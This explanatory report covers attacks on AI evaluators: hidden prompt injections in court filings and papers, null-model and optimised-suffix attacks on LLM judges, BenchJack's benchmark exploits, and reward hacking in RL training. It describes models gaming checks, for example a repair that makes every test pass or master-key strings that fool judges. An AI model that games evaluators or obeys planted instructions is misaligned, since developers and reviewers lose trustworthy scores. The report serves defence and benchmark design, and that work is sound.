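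On 6 August Judge Walter Spader revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff has to file on paper or in person. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes the sanction as probably the first of its kind in the United States. The Connecticut courts don't use AI to review filings or decide cases, so the hidden notes could not have swayed a ruling through the court's own systems. But opposing lawyers may use AI to review filings, and Spader objected to the secrecy itself. He compared the notes to an automated agent communicating secretly with a juror during a trial.

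Brazilian courts use AI, and they had punished lawyers for hidden prompts a few months earlier. On 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará state, ruled against two lawyers who had written a command in white text in a statement of claim. Sagin calls the ruling the country's first public precedent in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The court's AI tool, Galileu, flagged the command, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge imposed a joint penalty of 10% of the 842,500.87 reais claimed, or about 84,250 reais ($16,000).

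The lawyers in the Pará case may have been targeting their opponents' software rather than Galileu, the court's AI tool. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) records the case as an attack on Galileu. But the command was to write a superficial defence that left the claimant's documents unchallenged, and in an employment claim the employer's lawyers write the defence. Galileu would then have read the command because it processes the same file.

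In Salvador, a lawyer's appeal contained a hidden command to grant everything it asked for. Galileu detected this one too, and the regional labour court in Bahia imposed fines and made further investigation possible, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). The judge had technical staff confirm that the command was there.

Galileu detected hidden commands twice, whereas the models in the Wharton trials almost never mentioned them. How often Galileu misses them is unknown, because nobody can count the filings in which a hidden command went unnoticed.

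### Checking the file before the model reads it

Hidden text depends on a difference between two versions of one document, and an organiser can look for that difference directly. Gharami and colleagues divide the file into blocks $b_i$ and obtain the text of each block in two ways. The extractor $\mathcal{P}$ reads the stored characters, and optical character recognition (OCR), $\mathcal{O}$, reads an image of the page as a person would. The gap between them is

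$$\Delta_i = d\big(\mathcal{P}(b_i),\, \mathcal{O}(b_i)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how much two pieces of text differ. A large $\Delta_i$ points to words that are in the file but not on the page. A classifier then estimates whether those words look like an instruction. The altered font defeats a search for white text but not this comparison, because OCR reads the copyright notice while the extractor reads the instruction.

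PhantomLint, a tool by Murray and colleagues, works the same way. Gharami and colleagues report that its developers ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including every paper at the ICML 2025 conference, with very few false alarms. However, OCR takes time and makes mistakes.

A person should review whatever the comparison flags, since hidden text can be innocent. Scanned documents, for example, often carry an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable. The review is quick because the reader only has to compare one passage on the page with the words extracted from it.

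A second defence is to give the model images of the pages instead of extracted text. The author still writes everything the model reads, so $R$ in Fujiyama and Shamim's test stays at 1. But the model and the human readers now see the same pages, so any instruction has to appear where a supervisor, examiner or opposing lawyer may see it.

Sending page images along with the text is a much weaker defence. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted text that human readers could not see into 50 rejected papers and gave them to four automated reviewing systems. One of the four, their own, received each page as both image and text. It flagged the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those as serious ethical violations. The researchers attribute these detections partly to the images, in which the inserted text did not appear. But the system had the same kind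 of evidence for the other 42 papers and did not flag them.

The average score from that system rose by only 0.26 points out of 10, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.85, probably because the reviewer marked some papers up as instructed and marked others down for cheating. A fixed program that compares the two versions would be more dependable than a model, which may miss the injected instructions.

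These checks work best when the organiser runs the evaluator. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a private chatbot bypasses them, so the organiser has to scan each file at upload and send reviewers only a cleaned copy. The organiser also cannot choose that reviewer's model, and therefore cannot rely on it to resist injected instructions or to have had adversarial training like that of SafeReview's reviewer model.

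The Minas Gerais note recommends removing hidden text automatically and using a second model to audit the first. It also tells judges to use AI only for tasks such as summarising and searching, and never for weighing evidence or deciding the merits. This restriction limits what a successful injection can achieve, although a slanted summary can still mislead a judge who trusts it.

The note also supplies a defensive prompt, which tells the model to ignore commands in the filings and report any it finds, with the filer's name and the full text. This addresses the silence that Wanjura and colleagues observed, but the note gives no evidence of how well it works. The prompt also tells the model to draft a passage that condemns the party, sets the maximum fine and notifies the bar association and prosecutors, so a false detection would reach the judge as a fully drafted penalty. Elsewhere, the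 note describes a better procedure, in which the judge first asks the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt.

### Penalties and deterrence

Because the organiser knows who the author is, it can punish cheating as well as make it difficult. ICLR 2026 classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues. The Minas Gerais note lists fines for bad-faith litigation and for offending the dignity of the court, and argues that in the most serious cases a hidden prompt could be the crime of procedural fraud.

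A simple calculation gives the detection rate at which a penalty starts to deter. Suppose that an honest submission succeeds with probability $p$ and one with an injection succeeds with probability $q$ if nobody detects it. Success is worth 1. Detection has probability $d$ and brings rejection plus a penalty $F$. Cheating pays when

$$(1-d)\,q - dF > p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad d < \frac{q-p}{q+F}$$

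Suppose, with invented numbers, that the injection raises the chance of acceptance from 0.25 to 0.5 and that the penalty is twice the value of an acceptance. If an acceptance is worth 1, an honest author's expected gain is 0.25 and a cheat's is $0.5 - 2.5d$, where $d$ is the chance of detection. These are equal when $d$ is 0.1, so cheating is worse than honesty once the organiser detects more than 10% of attempts. The table changes one assumption at a time.

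| Illustrative case | $p$ | $q$ | $F$ | Detection rate at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 10% |
| Rejection is the only consequence | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| The author's honest chances are poor | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2 | 18% |
| The evaluator mostly resists the injection | 0.25 | 0.27 | 2 | About 1% |

The last row shows why resistant models and sanctions work well together. When an injection gains almost nothing, even occasional checks are enough to make it not worth the risk. Stronger deterrence is needed in the third row, because authors with the weakest work have the most to gain from an injection.

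Job applicants are close to the case in the second row. If the recruiter in the National Cyber Security Centre's example finds a hidden instruction in a CV, they can reject the applicant but cannot withdraw a degree or licence. The applicant can also send the same CV to other employers. Recruiters therefore have to rely more on checking files than on punishment.

Fines can also deter less than they seem to. If a claimant values a court victory at the full sum claimed, the penalty in Pará corresponds to an $F$ of only 0.1. With the success rates from the starting example, cheating would be worthwhile until the detection rate reached 42%, or 71% if the court still judged the claim on its merits after imposing the fine. The deterrent was probably stronger in practice, because the penalty fell on the lawyers, who would not normally keep the whole sum and have a professional reputation to protect.

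The calculation assumes that authors know the detection rate and care only about the average outcome. It also leaves out the harm of punishing someone innocent, which matters most when someone else hid the text. But an organiser can make detection of text hidden in a PDF nearly certain by scanning every submission. The evidence also stays in the file, so a scan years after publication can still expose the author.

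### Do hidden prompts only catch reviewers who break the rules?

Some authors defend hidden prompts in papers by saying that a human reviewer never sees them. If a conference bans AI reviewing, the prompt can affect only reviewers who break the ban. The plaintiff in Connecticut similarly defended his notes as an audit of whether the court was using AI.

The argument has some force where a ban exists, because reviewers do ignore such rules. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a survey in *Nature* in which more than half of researchers said they used AI in peer review, often against guidance. But many uses are now legitimate. ICML 2026 had a policy allowing reviewers to use language models that protect confidentiality, and AAAI-26 gave every paper an AI review. A hidden prompt works equally well on a reviewer who follows those rules.

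Collu and colleagues, as described by Gharami and colleagues, distinguish three aims for hidden text in a paper: to stop a model from producing a usable review, to prove that a reviewer used a model, and to make the review more favourable. Only the first two fit the defence that the text targets lazy reviewers. A demand for praise neither exposes nor punishes a lazy reviewer, and it disadvantages other authors competing for the same places.

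Editors can test for rule-breaking without that conflict of interest, because they gain nothing from a favourable verdict. Gharami and colleagues propose that an editor add to a paper a small pattern that human reviewers would ignore but a model would tend to repeat. The editor can apply this test to every paper and has grounds to investigate if the pattern turns up in a review. An author who wants to audit a conference or court could likewise notify it in advance and embed a request for a neutral marker instead of a good result.

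Such traps may soon stop working, because they depend on models acting on text planted in a document. The newer models in the Wharton trials mostly ignored planted instructions to raise grades. A reviewer who gives the model images of the pages would also avoid any trap that is invisible on the page.

### Persuasion without instructions

An author can raise a score without hiding anything or addressing the model. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far wording alone changes an AI review. The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions from across the range of human ratings. Each rewrite pushed one of six features of the writing up or down, and the models were told to preserve the methods, results and meaning. Together with further rewrites that combined all six features, this produced 4,200 manuscripts.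 Five models reviewed them under a standard prompt and a strict one.

The table gives the average change in the overall score out of 10, compared with the original paper.

| Feature of the writing | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
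| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

These shifts are small compared with the effect of a hidden instruction that raises two thirds of weak papers to an 8, but they can still matter near a threshold. The share of reviews scoring a paper 6 or more, which the researchers treat as a weak acceptance, was 13 percentage points higher when the wording stressed the evidence than when it played the evidence down.

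An author also needs little skill or feedback to benefit. When Claude Opus 4.8 raised all six features at once, the average score rose by 0.29 under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. A second pass raised scores further, and a third added very little. Showing the rewriter a review of its draft helped no more than running it again, so an author who can submit only once is hardly limited by it. The choice of rewriter matters much more, since the same procedure with GPT-5.5 raised scores by less than 0.05. The reviewer also matters, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower scores after most of the rewrites.

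The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and included instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points but did not make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to wording, so papers with favourable wording kept their advantage.

The study probably overstates the effect of style alone somewhat. The rewriters could alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered structural features such as citations and code, not the meaning of each sentence. Some reviewers may therefore have responded to real changes in a paper's claims. Most of the comparisons also used one review per manuscript.

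None of the defences against hidden text works here. The page and the extracted text match, a human reader sees the same words as the model, and there is no instruction for a filter to find. Sanctions do not apply either, because confident writing is not misconduct and journals encourage authors to present their work well. In the deterrence formula, $d$ is zero, so any gain makes the rewriting worthwhile. The effect can also occur without an attacker. For novelty and breadth of claims, most of the difference came from lower scores for cautious wording, so an honest author who carefully states the limits of a result can score lower than one who does not.

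## Developers who enter a model in a benchmark

A developer who enters a model in a benchmark controls every answer that the evaluator reads from that model, whereas someone who submits an essay controls only one text. AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, asks each model 805 questions and has GPT-4 compare each answer with one from a reference model. A developer can wrap the model in a small program that adds the same passage to all 805 answers or replaces them.

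Developers can also test attacks in advance far more than authors can. Where the prompt and the judge are public, as with BrowseComp-Plus, developers can try thousands of variants in private and enter only the best one. This testing needs little feedback. *Turning Bias into Bugs* describes BITE, which learns from the judge's scores alone which changes of style raise the score without changing the meaning.

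The developer has some disadvantages too. Chat answers are plain text, so the developer can't hide an instruction in the page layout, and anyone who reads the answers will see it. A passage repeated in hundreds of answers is also easier to notice than one odd line in one essay. If the test questions are private, the passage has to work on questions the developer has never seen.

### Phrases that raise any score

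The first demonstrations date from 2024. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text that ended with it. They assumed that the attacker could not reach the real judge, so they searched on a stand-in, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. The search starts with an empty phrase and adds one word at a time:

$$\delta_{l+1} = \arg\max_{w \in V}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{s}(x + \delta_{1:l} + w)\big]$$

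Here $V$ is a list of English words, $x$ is a text for the judge to score, $\delta_{1:l}$ is the phrase so far and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score. At each step, the search tries every word on the list and keeps the one that gives the highest average score.

A four-word phrase raised the stand-in's average score for the overall quality of machine-written news summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. A summary with the phrase almost always ranked first among 16. The search for phrases used only 40 summaries, and most of the phrases it found for scoring judges were strings of rare words of praise.

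The phrases worked less reliably on other judges. The one for overall quality raised the average score given by Llama-2-7B from 3.74 to 4.44 but slightly lowered the scores given by Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Phrases meant to raise ratings of how well a reply continued a conversation worked on nearly all the judges. A developer who can test phrases only on a substitute judge therefore can't be sure they will work on the real one, but most developers can query the real judge directly.

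### Why comparing two answers was harder to attack

The same search was much less effective when the judge compared two texts. Across four tests on the stand-in, four-word phrases raised the average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues therefore recommended comparison as a defence, although comparing every pair of texts takes much more computation than scoring each one.

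Their main explanation is that a judge that scores one text at a time sees only the attacked text, so the phrase only has to move the input into some odd region where the model tends to give high scores. A judge that compares two texts also sees an ordinary text, and the phrase has to make the judge prefer the attacked text whatever the ordinary one contains.

They also considered the order of the texts. Judges often favour one position, so evaluators commonly run each comparison in both orders and average the results:

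$$p_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(x_i, x_j) + 1 - F(x_j, x_i)\big]$$

where $F$ is the probability that the judge prefers the text it reads first. An attacker who wrote $x_i$ needs the phrase to raise $F$ in one order and lower it in the other. To test whether this was the obstacle, Raina and colleagues fixed the attacked text in one position and searched again. The attack improved only slightly, so the swapped order explains little of the resistance.

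Comparison did not hold up for long. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced JudgeDeceiver, which adds a sequence of tokens to one answer so that the judge picks that answer over all the others. The attacker knows the question and writes one answer but cannot see the competing answers, so the method rehearses against invented ones. It searches for the sequence $\delta$ that minimises

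$$\sum_i \big(L_{\text{align}}^{(i)} + \alpha L_{\text{enhance}}^{(i)}\big) + \beta L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

where $i$ runs over the rehearsals and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. In simplified notation, the terms are

$$L_{\text{align}}^{(i)} = -\log P(v \mid c_i, \delta)$$

$$L_{\text{enhance}}^{(i)} = -\log P(t \mid c_i, \delta, v_{<t})$$

$$L_{\text{perplexity}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(\delta_j \mid \delta_{<j})$$

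The first term falls as the judge becomes more likely to write $v$, a full sentence that declares the attacker's answer the best, after reading the prompt $c_i$, which contains made-up competing answers. Most of that sentence is the same whichever answer wins, so the second term depends only on the probability of $t$, the single token that names the winner, given the words before it. The third term falls as the sequence of $m$ tokens becomes more probable under a language model, which makes the sequence harder for a filter to detect.

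Shi and colleagues report that JudgeDeceiver had high success rates against two open-weight judges, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, on questions from two standard test sets, whichever position the attacked answer was in. It also did much better than handwritten injections. A similar attack in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) changed the decision in more than 30% of attempts on two judges with 3 billion parameters.

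JudgeDeceiver probably succeeded where the short phrases failed because it tailors its sequence to one question and optimises it against many possible rival answers at once. Its use of gradients, which show how each token affects the judge's output, seems to matter less by itself, because Raina and colleagues also tried a gradient method and it did not improve their universal phrases. The tailoring limits the attack's use on benchmarks, since a developer has to know a question in advance to prepare a sequence for it. Computing the gradients also requires the parameters of the judge or of a similar model.

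### One answer to every question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, later in 2024) describes an attack that works without access to the questions or the judge's parameters. It uses a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. The researchers tested it on three benchmarks that used GPT-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 model, as the judge.

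Their first constant answers, which contained self-praise or instructions to choose them, won fewer than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Persuasion can still help an answer that has some content. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong solutions to maths problems by up to 8% on average, and that judges that compare answers were also susceptible.

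The constant answer that worked imitates the layout of the evaluation prompt. It appears to close the field that holds the candidate's answer, then adds a fake question that asks for no output, followed by two empty answers. If the judge treats this as the real comparison, the two answers are tied. GPT-4 tended to choose the first answer in a tie, and the fake comparison labels that answer as the attacker's. When the order is reversed, the rival's real answer comes after the fake question and appears to violate its instruction to output nothing.

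This explains why comparing two answers gave no protection. When an attacker adds a phrase to the end of an answer, the judge must still prefer that answer to its rival, but the counterfeit text replaces that comparison with one the attacker designed.

Zheng and colleagues then put a string in front of the constant answer and improved the string by random search. The search changes one token at a time and keeps the change if the judge becomes more likely to choose the null model. For AlpacaEval they used ten public questions and 384 rounds, or at least 3,840 trial judgments.

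| Benchmark | What the judge does | Best verified model at the time | Constant answer written by hand | Constant answer after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares two answers | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Compares two answers | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench | Scores one answer out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. The correction helped the null model because its answer was short. Without the correction, the final win rate was 76.9%.

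A developer who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to enter a null model, since anyone who looked at its answers would see the fraud. Zheng and colleagues also appended the attack to genuine answers from GPT-3.5, which started from a higher win rate and rose above 90%. A developer could do the same with a mediocre model's answers, perhaps on only some of the questions, and the model would look unexpectedly good.

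The judges in these studies are old, and simple injections now mostly fail when leading models grade essays. But better models are not always safer against this attack. The hand-written answer won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge but only 2.9% with the much weaker Llama-3-8B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models are worse at following instructions, including an attacker's. A search against Llama-3-8B itself raised the win rate with that judge to 95.4%.

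### Flaws in the software around the judge

An LLM judge is only one part of a benchmark, and other parts are often weaker. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent first maps the places where the evaluator reads something the tested model can write. It then checks for eight kinds of flaw, and finally writes and runs an exploit meant to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks.

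BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for agents. On nine of them, its exploits passed about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, they passed a third.

| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, runs the agent's code in the same container as the tests that grade it |
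| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public code repository contained 5,000 questions with their answers |
| The evaluator runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench executed some final answers as Python |
| The agent's text enters a judge's prompt without protection | WebArena, a test of web tasks, inserted the answer directly among the judge's instructions |
| The scorer matches text too loosely | WebArena accepted a long list of possible answers if the right one was in it |
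| The scoring logic has gaps | Terminal-Bench counted a run with no test results as a pass |
| The evaluator trusts output that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read the score from a file that the agent could edit |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench gave a component administrator rights and control over the host's containers |

WebArena was the only one of the ten benchmarks that relied on an LLM judge, which decided whether a free-form answer matched the reference and whether the agent gave the right reason for calling a task impossible. The program pasted the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it began or ended, so a sentence in the answer could pass for part of the rubric. One verdict decided whether the agent passed the task, so a single successful injection could change the result.

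Wang and colleagues rated this kind of flaw as less severe than most of the others, partly because its effect depends on the judge model. None of the near-perfect scores required it. Their WebArena exploit passed all 812 tasks, mainly because the agent's browser could open a local file containing the reference answers. For tasks with an LLM judge, the program that replaced the agent's model also intercepted requests to the judge and returned favourable verdicts itself. The perfect score therefore does not measure how often an injection would sway a real judge.

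### Exploits by the model and cheating by its developer

BenchJack's exploits must be ones a model could carry out in a legitimate run. The run must start from the benchmark's official command and use either its standard agent program or a minimal one. The exploit can use only what the model could see and do during the evaluation, and nobody may alter the benchmark beforehand. Wang and colleagues treat a doctored agent program as cheating by the developer.

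In SWE-bench Verified, a model whose task is to repair a program can add a nine-line configuration file to its repair that makes every test report a pass. This counts as an exploit by the model because the model needs no outside help. The developer could get the same result by editing the scoring script before the run, but the model would then have played no part.

The WebArena exploit does not fit this rule well. A model could open the answer file during a normal run, but it could not respond to requests meant for the judge. That requires control of the connection between the benchmark and the judge, which in practice only a developer running the benchmark on their own computers has.

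A developer can arrange anything its model can do, so an audit under this rule gives a minimum for what a dishonest developer could achieve. The audit is weaker evidence about honest developers, because BenchJack reads the benchmark's source code before it attacks, which a tested model often cannot do, and Wang and colleagues did not show that models use these particular exploits in ordinary runs. However, models do sometimes find exploits that no human designed.

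### Which repairs worked

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, then reran BenchJack on the repaired version. The repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The table gives the share of tasks that its exploits could pass.

| Benchmark | Before repair | New attack after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
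| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

They continued with the first four benchmarks. After three rounds, the share was below 10% on all four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could find no further exploits in those two, but a more capable attacker might.

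The best predictor of success was whether the agent ran separately from the evaluator, so that it could not write what the grader read. Smaller repairs failed, as Terminal-Bench shows. Its repaired version put a random secret marker before and after the test results so that an agent could not print fake results in advance. But the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that ran the tests, so its forged results appeared between genuine markers.

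Separating the grader from the agent's environment also matters when a benchmark checks the state of a computer after the agent has finished. For about 300 of OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks, the grader relied on evidence from the agent's virtual machine, so an agent could create a file that satisfied the check without doing the work. Such a check is sound only if the agent can't produce the expected state without doing the task.

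The repair to WebArena's judge put markers around the agent's answer, removed any text that imitated the closing marker, limited the answer's length and required the verdict in a fixed format. Wang and colleagues say only that this reduces the risk of injection. The prompt that the null model beat also labelled each answer clearly, but it did not remove imitations of its labels.

The team turned these lessons into the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 questions for benchmark designers. They recommend, for instance, that designers compare an LLM judge's scores with those from fixed rules where possible. They also recommend running an agent that gives empty responses and treating any score above zero as a flaw. That test is easy to run, but it would have missed the weakness in AlpacaEval, where even persuasive constant answers won almost no comparisons. Designers who use an LLM judge should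 also try a constant answer that imitates their own judge prompt.

### Private questions and secret prompts

An organiser can keep the test questions, the evaluation prompt or the judge's name secret. Zheng and colleagues measured how much some of this secrecy helps, using Llama-3-8B as the judge on AlpacaEval.

| What the attacker has during the search | Null model's win rate |
|---|---|
| The official prompt and the test questions | 99.8% |
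| The official prompt and other public questions | 95.4% |
| Paraphrases of the prompt and other public questions | 92.1% |

Neither measure did much to stop this attack. Keeping the questions private is still useful, because it prevents a developer from training on the answers and from tailoring an attack to each question, as JudgeDeceiver does. It also has few drawbacks, since the organiser can publish examples of the same kind.

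The result for secret prompts is less conclusive than it looks, because the paraphrases changed the wording of the instructions but kept the layout and the labels around each answer, the parts that the null model imitates. A prompt with an unknown layout would be harder to imitate, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

The judge's identity may be the more valuable secret. The hand-written constant answer that did so well against GPT-4 won only 0.4% of comparisons when Llama-3-70B was the judge, and Raina and colleagues' phrases also transferred unevenly between judges. But secrecy stops helping when a developer guesses the judge and practises the attack on it, and there are only a few likely candidates. Choosing a particular maker's model offers little protection once the judge is known, because Li and colleagues tested ten judge models and found no family that resisted every attack.

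If the prompt and the judge are secret, other researchers can't repeat a result or look for bias, and honest developers can't measure their progress between entries. BenchJack found WebArena's missing separator by reading public code, and the same flaw in a secret prompt could have remained for years. Entrants would also have to trust the organiser not to change a secret prompt to favour someone.

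An organiser can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the prompt secret only until the round ends. Before each round, the organiser would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of both the prompt and the judge's name. Afterwards, the organiser would release them so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint. Developers could not rehearse on the exact prompt, but researchers could still examine it after the round. The next round's prompt would need a new layout, because new wording alone gives little protection.

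Keeping the judge's prompt secret works for a competition with fixed rounds. It works less well for a leaderboard that accepts entries all year, because the prompt has to stay secret for as long as scores need to be comparable, and developers learn something about it from each score they receive. Such a leaderboard is probably better off with a public prompt, private questions and a limit on the number of entries. The organiser could also regrade a sample of answers with a second, unnamed judge. An entry that scores far higher with the public judge than with the hidden one would deserve a closer look.

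### Running the model, publishing answers and disqualifying entries

Organisers can prevent many of the simplest ways to cheat by running the evaluation themselves. A developer who runs it can edit the answers and logs, pick the best of many attempts or intercept the judge's verdicts. If the organiser instead runs the model's parameters with a standard agent program, the developer can't do any of this or use a wrapper to add text to the answers.

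Companies rarely share the parameters of their best models, so organisers often have to send questions to the developer's servers. The developer can then read the questions as they arrive and add a wrapper that the organiser never sees. Even an organiser who has the parameters cannot rule out that the developer trained the model to produce text that sways the judge.

The organiser therefore needs to inspect the answers themselves. An attack that works on every question is hard for the developer to hide because it leaves a pattern, and a program that looks for long passages shared by unrelated answers would catch the null model. Publishing suspicious answers lets others confirm the finding and gives the developer a chance to explain. Publishing every answer would allow more thorough checks but would reveal much about the private questions, so it suits questions that the organiser is about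 to retire.

Inspection works less well against changes of style. A method like BITE can polish answers without putting the same passage in each one and, as with papers, persuasive wording doesn't break any rule. The benchmark instead needs a judge that is less sensitive to style.

The organiser can disqualify an entry if there is clear evidence of an attack. The threat of disqualification should deter an established company more than an anonymous entrant with no reputation to lose. But the organiser also has to decide who is to blame. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the project's history. The model did the copying, and the organiser could not tell from the score alone whether the developer had intended or even noticed it.

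A fair rule would treat the score and the developer separately. The organiser should withdraw any score that depends on an exploit, whoever devised it, because such a score doesn't measure the ability the benchmark tests. A ban should require evidence that the developer took part, such as a wrapper that inserts the attack or an altered scoring script. To apply BenchJack's distinction, the organiser can run the model with the standard agent program. If the exploit disappears, it probably came from the developer's own software. If it remains, the model produces it unaided, and only the developer's training records could show whether anyone trained the model to do so.

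## Models that learn to exploit the evaluator

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the answers of the model being trained (the policy) and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the grader is an LLM judge, the update also reinforces bad answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy learns to exploit these mistakes. The developer is usually the victim, because they wanted a better model and the high scores hide the fact that they didn't get one.

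### How training amplifies a mistake

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with rewards above their group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch. An answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore appears more often, is rewarded more often and becomes even more likely.

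A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast this can go. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, a worthless phrase that the judge always accepts. The other answers are honest attempts, of which 20% are correct, and the judge grades those accurately. After each round, the developer retrains the policy to reproduce the accepted answers in proportion. If exploits made up a share $p$ of the answers, their share in the next round is

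$$p' = \frac{p}{p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

so the odds of an exploit grow fivefold each round.

| Round | Exploits per 1,000 answers | Pass rate according to the judge | Answers that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 20.4% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 24 | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 111 | 28.9% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 385 | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 758 | 80.6% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 940 | 95.2% | 1.2% |

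The developer would notice almost nothing for three rounds, then see what looks like a breakthrough. Real training makes smaller updates and also improves the honest attempts, so the exploit usually needs hundreds of updates to take over.

Exploits spread more slowly when the questions are easy. If 80% of honest attempts were correct, the odds of an exploit would grow by only a quarter each round, and round 7 would have fewer than 4 exploits per 1,000 answers. GRPO behaves similarly. In a group of eight answers, an exploit has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted answers.

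### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers, under 30 tokens long, that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these openers, even though it had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it.

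Zhao and colleagues call such strings "master keys" because the same string works on many questions. They tried ten, including openers in several languages, punctuation marks and a single blank space, on a range of judges. The table shows the share of these empty answers that six of the judges marked correct across five sets of questions. The last column gives the share for the most successful combination of string and question set.

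| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The worst case matters more than the average in training, because the policy needs only one string that works.

Having judges reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to grade the answers.

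An exploit can also look like a good answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one that arose by accident in a set of 16 training runs. A policy based on Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to factual questions, learned to add headings, bullet points and invented background sections. Around step 400, its score on a separate test of short factual questions, also graded by GPT-4o, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's responses, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer.

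To confirm that the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share that GPT-4o accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Grading the exploiting policy's answers five times gave nearly identical results, so averaging repeated verdicts from one judge would not have revealed the error.

### Which exploits a policy can find

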